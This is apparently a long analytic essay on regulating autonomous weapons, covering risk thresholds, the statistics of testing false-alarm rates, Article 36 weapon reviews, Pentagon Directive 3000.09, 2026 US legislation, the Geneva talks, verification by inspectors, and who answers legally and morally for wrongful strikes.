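Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose that the limits be set by an international forum that includes armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations. They adapt a method from climate science that assesses a risk by the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what others do to reduce it. They would then place a weapon's risk on a grid of likelihood and severity, and adjust for the quality of the evidence, so that a low error rate with little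 testing behind it could count the same as a higher, well-measured one.

The grid they offer as a starting point is very coarse. It rates a major harm as a low risk if its likelihood is below 20 per cent, so a weapon that caused a massacre once in 1,000 missions would get the same rating as one that did so once in six. They acknowledge that critics have found many faults in such grids and suggest continuous scales instead.

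The forum would then weigh the military interest in a weapon against the principles it endangers, such as distinction. Blanchard and colleagues set out a formula for this but decline to put numbers into it, because governments have reached no consensus and any figures might look arbitrary. They also admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the global community whose tolerance for risk the forum should measure. The choice of members could determine the result, since a state that expects to launch the drones will probably tolerate more errors than one that expects to be attacked by them. A compromise between the two could still be unacceptable to the civilians who bear most of the risk. If a risk must be justifiable to each person exposed to it, those civilians' views should carry the most weight, but many of them live under governments that do not represent them, or in territories whose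 status is the subject of the war.

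## Who could verify a threshold, and by what tests

Once a government or an international forum has decided what risk is acceptable, somebody has to show that a given weapon stays within it. Testing can do this for one version of the software in one set of conditions. But the number of trials needed rises quickly as the permitted error rate falls, and people outside the military that owns the weapon rarely see the results.

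### How many trials a low error rate takes

Suppose a government requires a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000. Testers show the weapon protected vehicles one at a time and count how many it classifies as targets. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the probability that it classifies any one vehicle correctly is 1 − *f*. If the trials are independent, so that a mistake on one vehicle doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely, the probability that it classifies *n* vehicles in a row correctly is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

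A weapon that errs exactly once in 1,000 would get through 100 trials without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean run of 100 proves almost nothing. The testers need a run long enough that a weapon this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing it cleanly:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms shows that *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2. The testers therefore need 2,995 trials on protected vehicles without an error. Dividing three by the permitted rate gives nearly the same answer.

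| False-alarm rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

In the earlier example of drones searching 10,000 vehicles for 100 lawful targets, keeping wrongful strikes to 1 per cent of all strikes required a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. Confirming that rate would take almost 30,000 trials without a false alarm.

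The 95 per cent means that a weapon whose rate is too high will fail the test at least 19 times in 20. It is not the chance that a weapon that passes is good enough, because that also depends on how many bad weapons are tested. A government that tested 100 weapons with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 should expect about five to pass.

Testers can allow for an occasional mistake if they run more trials. They need 4,742 trials to allow one error and about 6,300 to allow two, and they must decide how many errors to allow before they start. A test that allows no errors often fails weapons that meet the standard. A weapon that errs once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of passing, and even one that errs once in 10,000 fails about a quarter of the time.

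Developers whose software fails a test will change it and try again. Even if the changes achieve nothing, a weapon with a rate of one in 1,000 has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so whoever judges the result needs to know about the failed attempts. The judge also needs new images for each attempt, because developers who have seen the old ones can train the software on them.

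Independent trials are hard to get from recorded images. Thirty photographs of each of 100 vehicles make 3,000 pictures, but if the software tends to get all thirty pictures of a vehicle right or all thirty wrong, they are worth little more than 100 trials. A test of 100 trials with no false alarms rules out only false-alarm rates above about 3 per cent.

Flying a drone against real vehicles avoids some of these problems but is slow. At 20 trials a day, 2,995 trials take five months. Software can process stored images in minutes, though somebody first has to collect them and establish what each vehicle was. Tests on stored images also cannot show whether the drone would have flown closer for a second look.

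### Why the result goes out of date

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. When engineers replace the fuze in a shell, they can mostly test just the fuze, because the rest of the shell has not changed. But retraining a classifier changes a very large number of internal values together, so a version that has learned to recognise a new launcher may also have started to mistake milk lorries for it. Ukrainian developers retrain their models constantly as Russian forces adapt. An army that retrained every month and needed five months of flights to test each version would always be fighting with an untested one. Rerunning stored images after each update catches some new mistakes without new flights, but only for the kinds of vehicle in those images.

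New terrain creates a similar problem. The earlier example, with a rule for each combination of terrain, weather, crew and enemy tactic, had 600 combinations. Proving a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 in each would take about 1.8 million trials. If testers instead spread 2,995 trials across all of them, each combination would get about five, and five trials without a false alarm cannot rule out a rate of 45 per cent.

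Software with a low average error rate may also consistently misidentify one type of vehicle. Suppose it mistakes every water tanker of one make for a launcher, and these tankers are one in 5,000 of the vehicles that testers draw from. Its false-alarm rate in testing is then one in 5,000, well inside the limit, and it has a 55 per cent chance of passing without an error. In a district where one vehicle in 20 is such a tanker, its false-alarm rate is one in 20.

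An enemy is a bigger problem for testing than an unlucky choice of district. The arithmetic assumes that the vehicles in the test are a random sample of those the weapon will meet, but an enemy who wants to discredit or waste the weapon will choose cases deliberately. Testers can employ a team to play the enemy and try to fool the software. If the team fails for a month, that is useful evidence about that team's ingenuity, but testers can't turn it into a reliability percentage against the next opponent.

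### Simulation, narrow conditions and evidence from the field

Simulation lets testers create cases that are rare, dangerous or illegal to stage, such as a school bus stopping between two burning tanks, and run a million of them overnight. But a million runs without an error prove a low error rate only in the simulated world, and the people who built it may have left out the same things as the people who trained the classifier. The robot arm for catching space debris, for example, seemed to meet its requirements until engineers tried real hardware. Simulation is much better at finding errors than at proving there are none, because a single error that testers can reproduce on a real vehicle is informative even if the simulation is wrong in other ways.

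Restricting where a weapon may operate reduces the testing needed to verify its reliability. Suppose a commander will accept an average of one false alarm in every ten missions. If the drone examines 9,900 protected vehicles on each mission, its false-alarm rate has to be about one in 99,000, and proving that takes nearly 300,000 trials without a false alarm. If the drone stays inside a closed military zone where about ten civilian vehicles might stray, a rate of one in 100 is enough, and 299 such trials can prove it. A short search at a fixed time of day also reduces the number of conditions to test. Somebody still has to check that only about ten vehicles are likely to stray into the zone, because if a staff officer underestimates that number, a rate of one in 100 may not be enough.

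Field records can show what share of actual strikes were wrongful, which laboratory tests cannot. If an army investigates 299 randomly chosen strikes and finds every target lawful, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one strike in 100 was wrongful, for that period and that kind of fighting. It can also set a rule in advance, for example that it will ground the weapon after a second wrongful strike. But this evidence comes from real deaths, and it is only as good as the investigations. In the American-led coalition's air war in Iraq, investigations missed many of the civilians killed.

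An army can get some of the benefit of combat testing without the deaths by running the software on unarmed reconnaissance drones. The software records what it would have struck, and analysts later work out what each object was. These flights provide realistic terrain and weather, and many more protected vehicles than a test range could supply. They probably produce the best evidence available before the weapon's first use, though they are unlikely to include attempts to deceive it, because an enemy who does not yet know about the weapon has no reason to try.

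### Reviews under Article 36

Armies could apply a threshold through an existing procedure, the weapon review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the Protocol's parties to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons. In Britain, lawyers in the Ministry of Defence conduct the reviews, while Sweden uses a delegation that includes medical and technical experts as well as lawyers. The United States never joined the Protocol, but its military lawyers have reviewed new weapons since the 1970s.

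Researchers usually count only about twenty states known to review weapons regularly, a small fraction of the Protocol's parties. Some of the others buy weapons from states that review them, but an exporter's review may not fit the importer's treaties or the places where the importer will fight.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon can attach conditions to its approval. If they conclude that a drone cannot tell soldiers from civilians, they may approve it for use against warships and forbid its use in towns. Such conditions suit autonomous weapons, whose lawfulness depends heavily on the setting. But Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate, and it requires a state only to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited, not to publish anything. Outsiders usually cannot learn whether a review took place, what test results the lawyers saw, or whether they ever rejected anything.

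In a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Alan Backstrom, an engineer, and Ian Henderson, an Australian military lawyer, examined how these reviews should account for reliability. They want lawyers, engineers and future operators to work together from early in a weapon's development. Engineers would then know what the law requires while they can still change the design, and lawyers would learn to ask how often the weapon fails, in what conditions, and how much testing supports the reliability figure. They also point out that new weapons are often so highly classified that the people who need to share details cannot easily do so, which means secrecy weakens the state's own review as well as outside scrutiny.

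Their approach would improve most reviews, but a lawyer who learns that a drone's false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence, still has no legal figure to compare it with. Almost any drone with a working camera would pass the traditional test of whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Reviews also tend to happen once, before a weapon enters service, but software that engineers retrain every few weeks needs something closer to continuous supervision.

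### Directive 3000.09 and the order to rewrite it

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who assesses the area and decides to launch can satisfy this requirement, even if no one controls each shot.

The 2023 version requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. After software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work. None of these requirements includes a numerical standard.

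Some proposed weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", a term that could apply widely in wartime.

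A defence secretary can change the directive because it is only a policy. Congress has responded with three successive reporting requirements in the annual defence bills, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) trace in *The NDAA*. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and fields, and notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver. The waiver notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues would also require the Pentagon to report extensions, so that a temporary waiver cannot last for years without Congress knowing. Congress learns of the department's decisions through these three requirements, but none of them obliges the department to hand over test results.

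On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also called for deliberate adoption of systems that respect the chain of command. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update.

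A strategy memo that Hegseth issued in January, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, shows the pressure for speed. It states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument, because if a rival fields a weapon two years earlier, soldiers and perhaps civilians who might have lived will die. But weighing those deaths against the harm from an insufficiently tested weapon requires an estimate of that harm, which only testing can provide.

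The office best placed to run such tests has been shrinking. Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge, independently of the armed services, whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying much of its work was redundant. The administration's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The services can still test their own weapons, and some of the office's work may well have duplicated theirs, but a service that has already promised a new drone to its commanders has an obvious interest in seeing it pass.

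### The Coons and Reed bill

Just Security reports that five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The most influential is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced. It would turn much of the directive into law and make it official policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" under continuous and rigorous human oversight.

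The bill defines autonomous weapons much as the directive does, and includes those whose operators can override them. It places a weapon in Level 1 if its failure to act as designed would pose little or no danger to human life, and in Level 2 if the danger would be moderate to high. Oddly, it applies the same reviews to both levels.

Before anyone builds a prototype, the under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify six things:

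- that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment;
- that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intends, or stops or asks for instructions;
- that its targeting logic takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- that its safety and security features reduce the probability and consequences of failure;
- that plans exist for testing it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures;
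- that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding, a second verification would require the department to have demonstrated the controls, training and tactics, updated the legal review, and set up monitoring for changes in the environment or data that could make the weapon fail. The under secretary would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs but would no longer need the policy chief's agreement. This would leave the decision to fewer people than the current directive does, and the person deciding is also responsible for promoting new technology.

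The bill requires the testing to be good enough for "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This is the right principle, since a weapon that might hit a school bus needs more proof than one that might hit a decoy, but the bill does not set an error rate or a confidence level. The director of the test office would oversee the trials, which would have to look for unexpected behaviour, confirm that engineers can quickly retrain the software to correct a fault, and cover any new way of operating that an update introduces.

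Each verification would last three years. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would also count as verified, which could be a large loophole if the department treats a retrained classifier as such a variant. The bill's separate rules on testing software changes reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. The under secretary could also waive the updated legal review for more than a year during a conflict or for a compelling national interest.

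Ten categories of weapon would be exempt from both the policy and the reviews. Most are simple or defensive, such as mines, unguided bombs, and operator-supervised weapons that fire at incoming missiles or other equipment to stop a sudden or massed attack. Patriot batteries seem to belong in the operator-supervised group when they defend against missiles, even though their misclassifications in 2003 are among the best documented.

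The tenth exemption is the closest thing in American legislation to a reliability threshold. It covers a weapon that no person continuously monitors, provided the defence secretary has determined after a full review that it is "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

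The bill requires a comparison with the realistic alternative, which is the right baseline, for a particular use. A weapon that merely matches supervised ones would not qualify. But the bill does not specify how much safer the weapon must be, for whom, or how sure the secretary must be. "Safer" could refer to American troops as easily as to civilians in the area. Showing that the weapon is safer could also require a very large number of trials. If the supervised weapon gives a false alarm once in 1,000 trials and the unsupervised one once in 2,000, testers would need about 47,000 trials of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the rates were 10 and 5 per cent, they would need about 430 trials of each.

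An exempt weapon would no longer need routine testing, a way for operators to deactivate it, or a new verification after three years. The test director's duties would not cover it either, because they apply only to weapons under the policy. Read literally, the bill would free the weapon from further checks because it once did well in them, although its performance could decline after an update or against a new enemy. The ban on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still apply. A better exemption would last only as long as the comparison held, and would require the department to repeat the comparison.

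### What remains in the annual defence bill

The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons and Reed bill into its draft of the defence bill for 2027, which it approved in June by 18 votes to nine. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft also includes substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Kelly's bill would forbid the Pentagon to field an autonomous weapon until the test director certified that it met the department's reliability standards. It would also require another test after any significant software update or change of environment, which deals with outdated results better than a fixed three-year period.

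The committee's draft would require ways for people to intervene, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a repository of failures and near misses. The records and the repository may be the most important parts for verification, because they would let the department estimate error rates in the field. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The directive already uses that standard and permits autonomous weapons, so the ban is less strict than it sounds.

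The Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) page lists a section 1647 with the same title as the main section of the Coons and Reed bill, and a section 1653 on human oversight of the use of force. It is less clear whether the committee's version keeps the exemption for "safer and more reliable" weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the draft does not directly address the Pentagon's power to waive its reviews.

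The House version is looser. It would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for each use of force. It also covers decision-support software. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the war with Iran had shown the need for rules on such software too.

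In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft. In early December, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still bargaining over other parts of the defence bill. So as of 5 December, no American statute requires an autonomous weapon to meet any reliability standard. The committee's text remains a proposal that negotiators could keep, weaken or drop. A law from the previous year's defence bill requires only that the Pentagon develop a general framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027.

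### The talks in Geneva

Other countries have little reason to trust a standard that Washington both sets and checks. Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a result.

The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. The ICRC would also limit how long these weapons operate, how wide an area they cover and how often they strike, and would require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

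Almost none of these rules require a measured error rate. Inspectors could check a weapon's maximum flight time or the list of targets in its software more easily than they could estimate its false alarms. The limits would also make statistical proof less demanding, as in the closed military zone example. But they would prohibit some weapons that might do less harm than the soldiers or shells they replaced, which advocates of autonomy consider too great a drawback.

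The draft that diplomats negotiated in Geneva borrowed some of this approach. Versions circulated in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", legal reviews and testing before use, and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. They left out the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, set no numerical standard of reliability, and created no international inspectors.

In November 2026 governments had to decide what to do with this work. Days earlier, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on legally binding rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the conference agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. It did not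 settle whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

This goes further than the talks had gone since 2014, but it does not bring outside verification much closer. A nonbinding text could still be useful if it set out a format for reporting tests, including the number of trials, the errors and the conditions, because states could adopt it without admitting inspectors.

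### What secrecy protects and what outsiders could check

Armies have good reasons to hide some test results. A list of the images that fooled a classifier would show an enemy how to disguise a launcher, or how to make a bus look like one. Sensor data can reveal how far a drone can see and in what weather. And if only one side publishes its failures, its opponents gain an advantage while their own failures stay hidden.

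People who want test results disclosed can point out that official figures for the F-117's accuracy, the M85's dud rate and civilian deaths from coalition air strikes were all too favourable, and that auditors, ordnance experts and reporters had to correct them. Secret results also cannot reassure the people who live where the weapon will fly, or a neighbouring state deciding whether to build its own.

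The argument for secrecy is strong for images and patterns of failure but much weaker for the total numbers of trials and errors. An army could report that its software made no errors in 2,995 trials on civilian vehicles, in daylight and open country, without releasing any images. An enemy would learn from this that the army had not tested the software at night, but so would the country's legislators, who ought to know this before the army uses the software at night.

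Domestic checks are the easiest to arrange, since a test office or a legislative committee can see classified results without publishing them. But they depend on the government leaving the office its staff and independence. Allies could also check one another, since they already share many secrets. The Patriot's victims in 2003 included a British crew, so Britain had a direct interest in how American batteries classified aircraft. Neither domestic nor allied checks would persuade an adversary.

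Inspectors would need a test that reveals very little about the weapon. They could load their own images into a sealed computer that runs the weapon's software and reports only the number of errors. Britain and Norway developed a comparable device to help inspectors confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without seeing its design. It would be harder to confirm that the drones run the same software as the sealed computer. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the program, on a random selection of weapons. But a state could still change the software soon after the inspection, either to cheat or because it needed a legitimate update.

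The last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons also relied on mutual inspection, but its inspectors could count missiles and warheads at known bases. Inspectors of software would have no such quantity to count. Even the nuclear inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, suggested in 2013 that inspectors could check records of past attacks. An army would keep a sealed file on each attack, including the images and the orders, and would deposit only the file's digital fingerprint with an international body. Nobody could reconstruct the file from the fingerprint, so depositing it would reveal no secrets. If inspectors later asked for a file, they could confirm that nobody had altered it since the attack.

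Gubrud and Altmann meant their method to confirm that a person had controlled each strike, but it could also test a reliability claim. If 1 per cent of an army's strikes were wrongful, a random sample of 299 files would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would also need a reliable count of strikes, so that an army could not leave out the wrongful ones. A drone that loses its radio link and then destroys itself in the attack would leave no images to seal. Even if a file survived, its images might show a man carrying a long object across a yard but not whether he was a soldier.

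## Whether a threshold settles who answers for wrongful deaths

Suppose inspectors open one of those sealed files and learn that the man crossing the yard was a farmer carrying a pipe. They now know the strike was wrongful, but they still have to work out who should answer for his death.

It is sometimes easy to say who answers for a wrongful death. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites Ukrainian officials and drone experts who concluded that operators had chosen where to send it. Sending an experimental weapon into a city is clearly wrong, and the people who did it are to blame, although they may never face a court. It is harder to say who answers when a careful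 army uses a well-tested weapon and it still kills a civilian.

### Sparrow's argument, premise by premise

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an autonomous weapon that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The weapon has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but they do not justify the attack. A pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow could find nobody to charge in the pilot's place. His argument has four premises:

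1. Killing in war is permissible only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths.
2. It is unfair to blame the programmers. If they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, its users accepted that risk, and if the weapon really chooses for itself, its choices are not theirs.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander, who cannot control or predict those choices.
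4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons in war is wrong. He has in mind machines far more autonomous than a drone with an image classifier, ones that learn from experience and act in ways their makers did not foresee. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for an officer to control them fully but are too immature to bear the blame.

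Making autonomous weapons more reliable does not weaken the premise that someone must be responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow argues that an army that respects its enemies must let someone answer for killing them, and this reason is as strong for five deaths as for five thousand. But the premise is too strong if answering for a death means taking the blame for it. A shell with a hidden flaw may hit a farmhouse even though everyone who made, stored and fired it took proper care, and few people conclude that artillery is impermissible. A more plausible premise is that someone must have a duty to explain what happened, compensate the survivors and try to prevent a repetition. An army could give that duty to a named officer whatever its weapon's error rate.

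A measured error rate clarifies the programmers' responsibility. Programmers who report it honestly have told users what to expect, and they deserve blame only for careless work or for hiding what they knew.

Reliability matters most to the premise about commanders. Sparrow objects that officers would sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control", in a passage that Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017) quotes as the classic statement of the argument. An officer who knows that a weapon errs once in 1,000 strikes cannot tell which strike will go wrong, but knows what kind of mistake to expect and roughly how often. Civil courts often treat that knowledge as enough for liability. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that people need to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens, so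 someone who deploys an AI agent cannot use its unpredictability as a defence.

However, each improvement in reliability makes the officer less to blame for a wrongful strike. Releasing a drone over a town looks reckless if it errs once in ten strikes, but if it errs once in 100,000, releasing it looks much like firing a shell with a hidden flaw. So a more reliable weapon should cause fewer wrongful deaths, but a larger share of them will be no one's fault.

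A machine's error rate doesn't determine whether it can be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes Sparrow's view that machines are unsuitable subjects of punishment. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) disagrees, holding that robots cannot be criminally liable because they have no intentions, only internal states that respond to inputs.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow relies on an incoherent idea, a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the machine decides, it is responsible, and if it only carries out a program, the people behind it are. This argument is convincing for today's classifiers, which sort images, but weaker for the machines Sparrow had in mind, because child soldiers are an example of agents who make decisions without being fully responsible for them.

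### Five wrongful strikes in 5,000

Suppose a government certifies a drone for attacking armoured vehicles by day in open country, with a wrongful-engagement share of one in 1,000, and its army makes 5,000 strikes with it. The expected number of wrongful strikes is five, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent.

If 50 commanders each order 100 of these strikes, each commander has about a 90 per cent chance of ordering no wrongful strike. Each can truthfully say that they did not expect to kill a civilian, but the minister who approved all 5,000 strikes cannot truthfully say so.

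Imagine that exactly five strikes are wrongful. The drone has performed as certified and nobody has broken a rule, so the commanders have little to answer for, though they should still give the facts. If anyone is at fault, it is whoever decided that one in 1,000 was good enough. Simpson and Müller would say that if this tolerance level was justified, nobody acted wrongly. Legislators and journalists can still challenge the figure, but only if the government has stated it.

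If the army counts twelve wrongful strikes, it has strong evidence that the certificate is wrong, because a drone that met its certificate would cause twelve or more in only about one campaign in 180. Eight wrongful strikes would be much weaker evidence, because such a drone would cause eight or more in about 13 per cent of campaigns. An army might decide in advance to ground the drone at the tenth wrongful strike, but a drone with twice the certified rate would finish about 46 per cent of campaigns without reaching ten.

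Even when the excess is obvious, nobody can say which seven of the twelve strikes a better drone would have avoided. Courts face the same problem when a toxic substance raises the number of cancers in a workforce, and some have divided liability in proportion to the added risk. Fault is easier to establish here than causation. Testers may have cut corners, engineers may have retrained the software without retesting it, or commanders may have kept flying the drone after the count passed the limit.

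A threshold is most useful for assigning blame when an officer ignores its conditions. If a captain releases a drone over a town at night and its certificate excludes such flights, the captain's error is clear from the certificate. Headquarters is to blame instead if it ordered the flight or never told the crew about the limits.

If the manufacturer hid failed tests, or an official signed the certificate without looking at the results, commanders who relied on the certificate in good faith have an excuse, but the people who misled them do not. Even so, victims' families may get no compensation from those people. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 1992 because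 American law bars such claims over combat in time of war. Prosecutors could still charge a dishonest manufacturer with defrauding the government.

### Named roles and accepted losses

Miller's account of responsibility fits certification well. He holds that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for unjust harm caused by a weapon they deploy if they knew, or should have known, that it could cause such harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. He gives the example of a soldier who reports a man burying a bomb, analysts who confirm it from drone video, a commander who orders the strike and an operator who fires. He holds each of them responsible for the whole killing, jointly with the others.

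Miller argues that governments can close responsibility gaps by redesigning jobs so that a particular person has a duty to check something and is liable for failing to. Certification creates several such jobs. Schulzke reaches a similar conclusion in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility and can do so for autonomous weapons.

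Miller also distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy. By that distinction, the minister who accepted the certified rate is responsible for the deaths from the five expected strikes and owes the public an explanation, even if accepting the rate was the right decision. But Miller does not think well-designed roles are enough, and he would still prohibit weapons that nobody can override after activation.

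When a hundred people share responsibility, each can blame the other ninety-nine. Miller suggests that courts might hold a whole unit criminally liable for very bad outcomes and punish commanders more heavily than their subordinates. That would reduce the incentive to shift blame, but it could also give the unit a strong reason to hide its mistakes.

The main objection to a threshold is that it can lead a government to treat some wrongful deaths as permitted. Once a government has accepted five wrongful strikes in 5,000, it may treat the fifth as a routine failure that needs little explanation. An officer whose unit has had no errors by the last week of a campaign might even feel free to accept a doubtful target. Investigators would have less reason to visit strike sites, so the army would find fewer mistakes and the weapon would appear to meet its certified error rate. The American-led coalition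 in Iraq overlooked many of the civilians it killed even though it had no such rate to protect.

Civil aviation suggests that armies could set a reliability threshold and still investigate every suspected wrongful strike, whatever the running total. Regulators require that any failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they usually take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. Yet investigators look for the cause of every crash, however good the fleet's record is, and leave blame to the courts. An army would face less pressure to investigate, because a crashed airliner is hard to overlook and the passengers' governments demand answers, while a family in a bombed village often has nobody to speak for it.

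### Recklessness and war crimes

Criminal courts generally require a guilty mind as well as a wrongful act. Broadly, a person is reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. A commander who has read a drone's error rate knows of a risk, but whether it is serious and unjustified depends on the rate, the place and the purpose of the strike. Using a drone that errs once in ten strikes to destroy an empty truck in a crowded town would probably be reckless. Using the certified drone within its conditions probably would not. The certificate would be good evidence for the defence, because it would show that the government had judged the risk acceptable, but it would be equally good evidence against an officer who ignored its conditions.

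The International Criminal Court normally requires more than recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, requires both intent and knowledge. A person meets the standard by knowing that a consequence will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the judges in the Katanga case read as virtual certainty. They confirmed that foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it, known as *dolus eventualis*, is not enough.

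A commander who orders one strike with the certified drone takes a 0.1 per cent risk of hitting the wrong target, which is far from virtual certainty. The minister who approves all 5,000 strikes is 99.3 per cent sure that at least one will be wrongful. This does not make the minister guilty of the war crime of intentionally directing an attack against civilians, because knowing that some attacks will go wrong is different from aiming one at civilians. If the two were the same, almost every government that fought a long air war would be guilty.

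Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, has examined whether a broader reading of the crime could cover people who knowingly accept the risk of hitting civilians. The institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises her finding that even this lower standard would fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because automation changes what they perceive and think about. For example, it may never occur to operators who have seen a system choose correctly 999 times that the next target could be a bus, so they would not have consciously accepted that risk. A very reliable weapon would make awareness of the risk especially hard to prove.

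Additional Protocol I gives prosecutors slightly more room. It makes "wilfully" attacking civilians a grave breach, and in 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this word covers recklessness, in the case of a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled Sarajevo and sniped at its residents. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) identifies another difference, which is that the Protocol's crimes require death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack require only the conduct itself.

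That difference matters if an operator sees a mistake coming and does nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes another of Bo's articles, about a weapon instructed to attack a tank that instead targets a bus full of civilians. Some legal systems treat failing to prevent a result as equivalent to causing it. The doctrine usually applies only to crimes that require a result, so an operator who could have stopped the weapon might be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute. It also requires the operator to have a working way to stop the weapon, which a low error rate does not provide.

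National military law can punish lesser faults. American courts martial can convict soldiers of negligent dereliction of duty, or of manslaughter through culpable negligence, without proof that anyone meant to attack civilians. A written operating limit would make such charges easier to prove.

### Commanders and states

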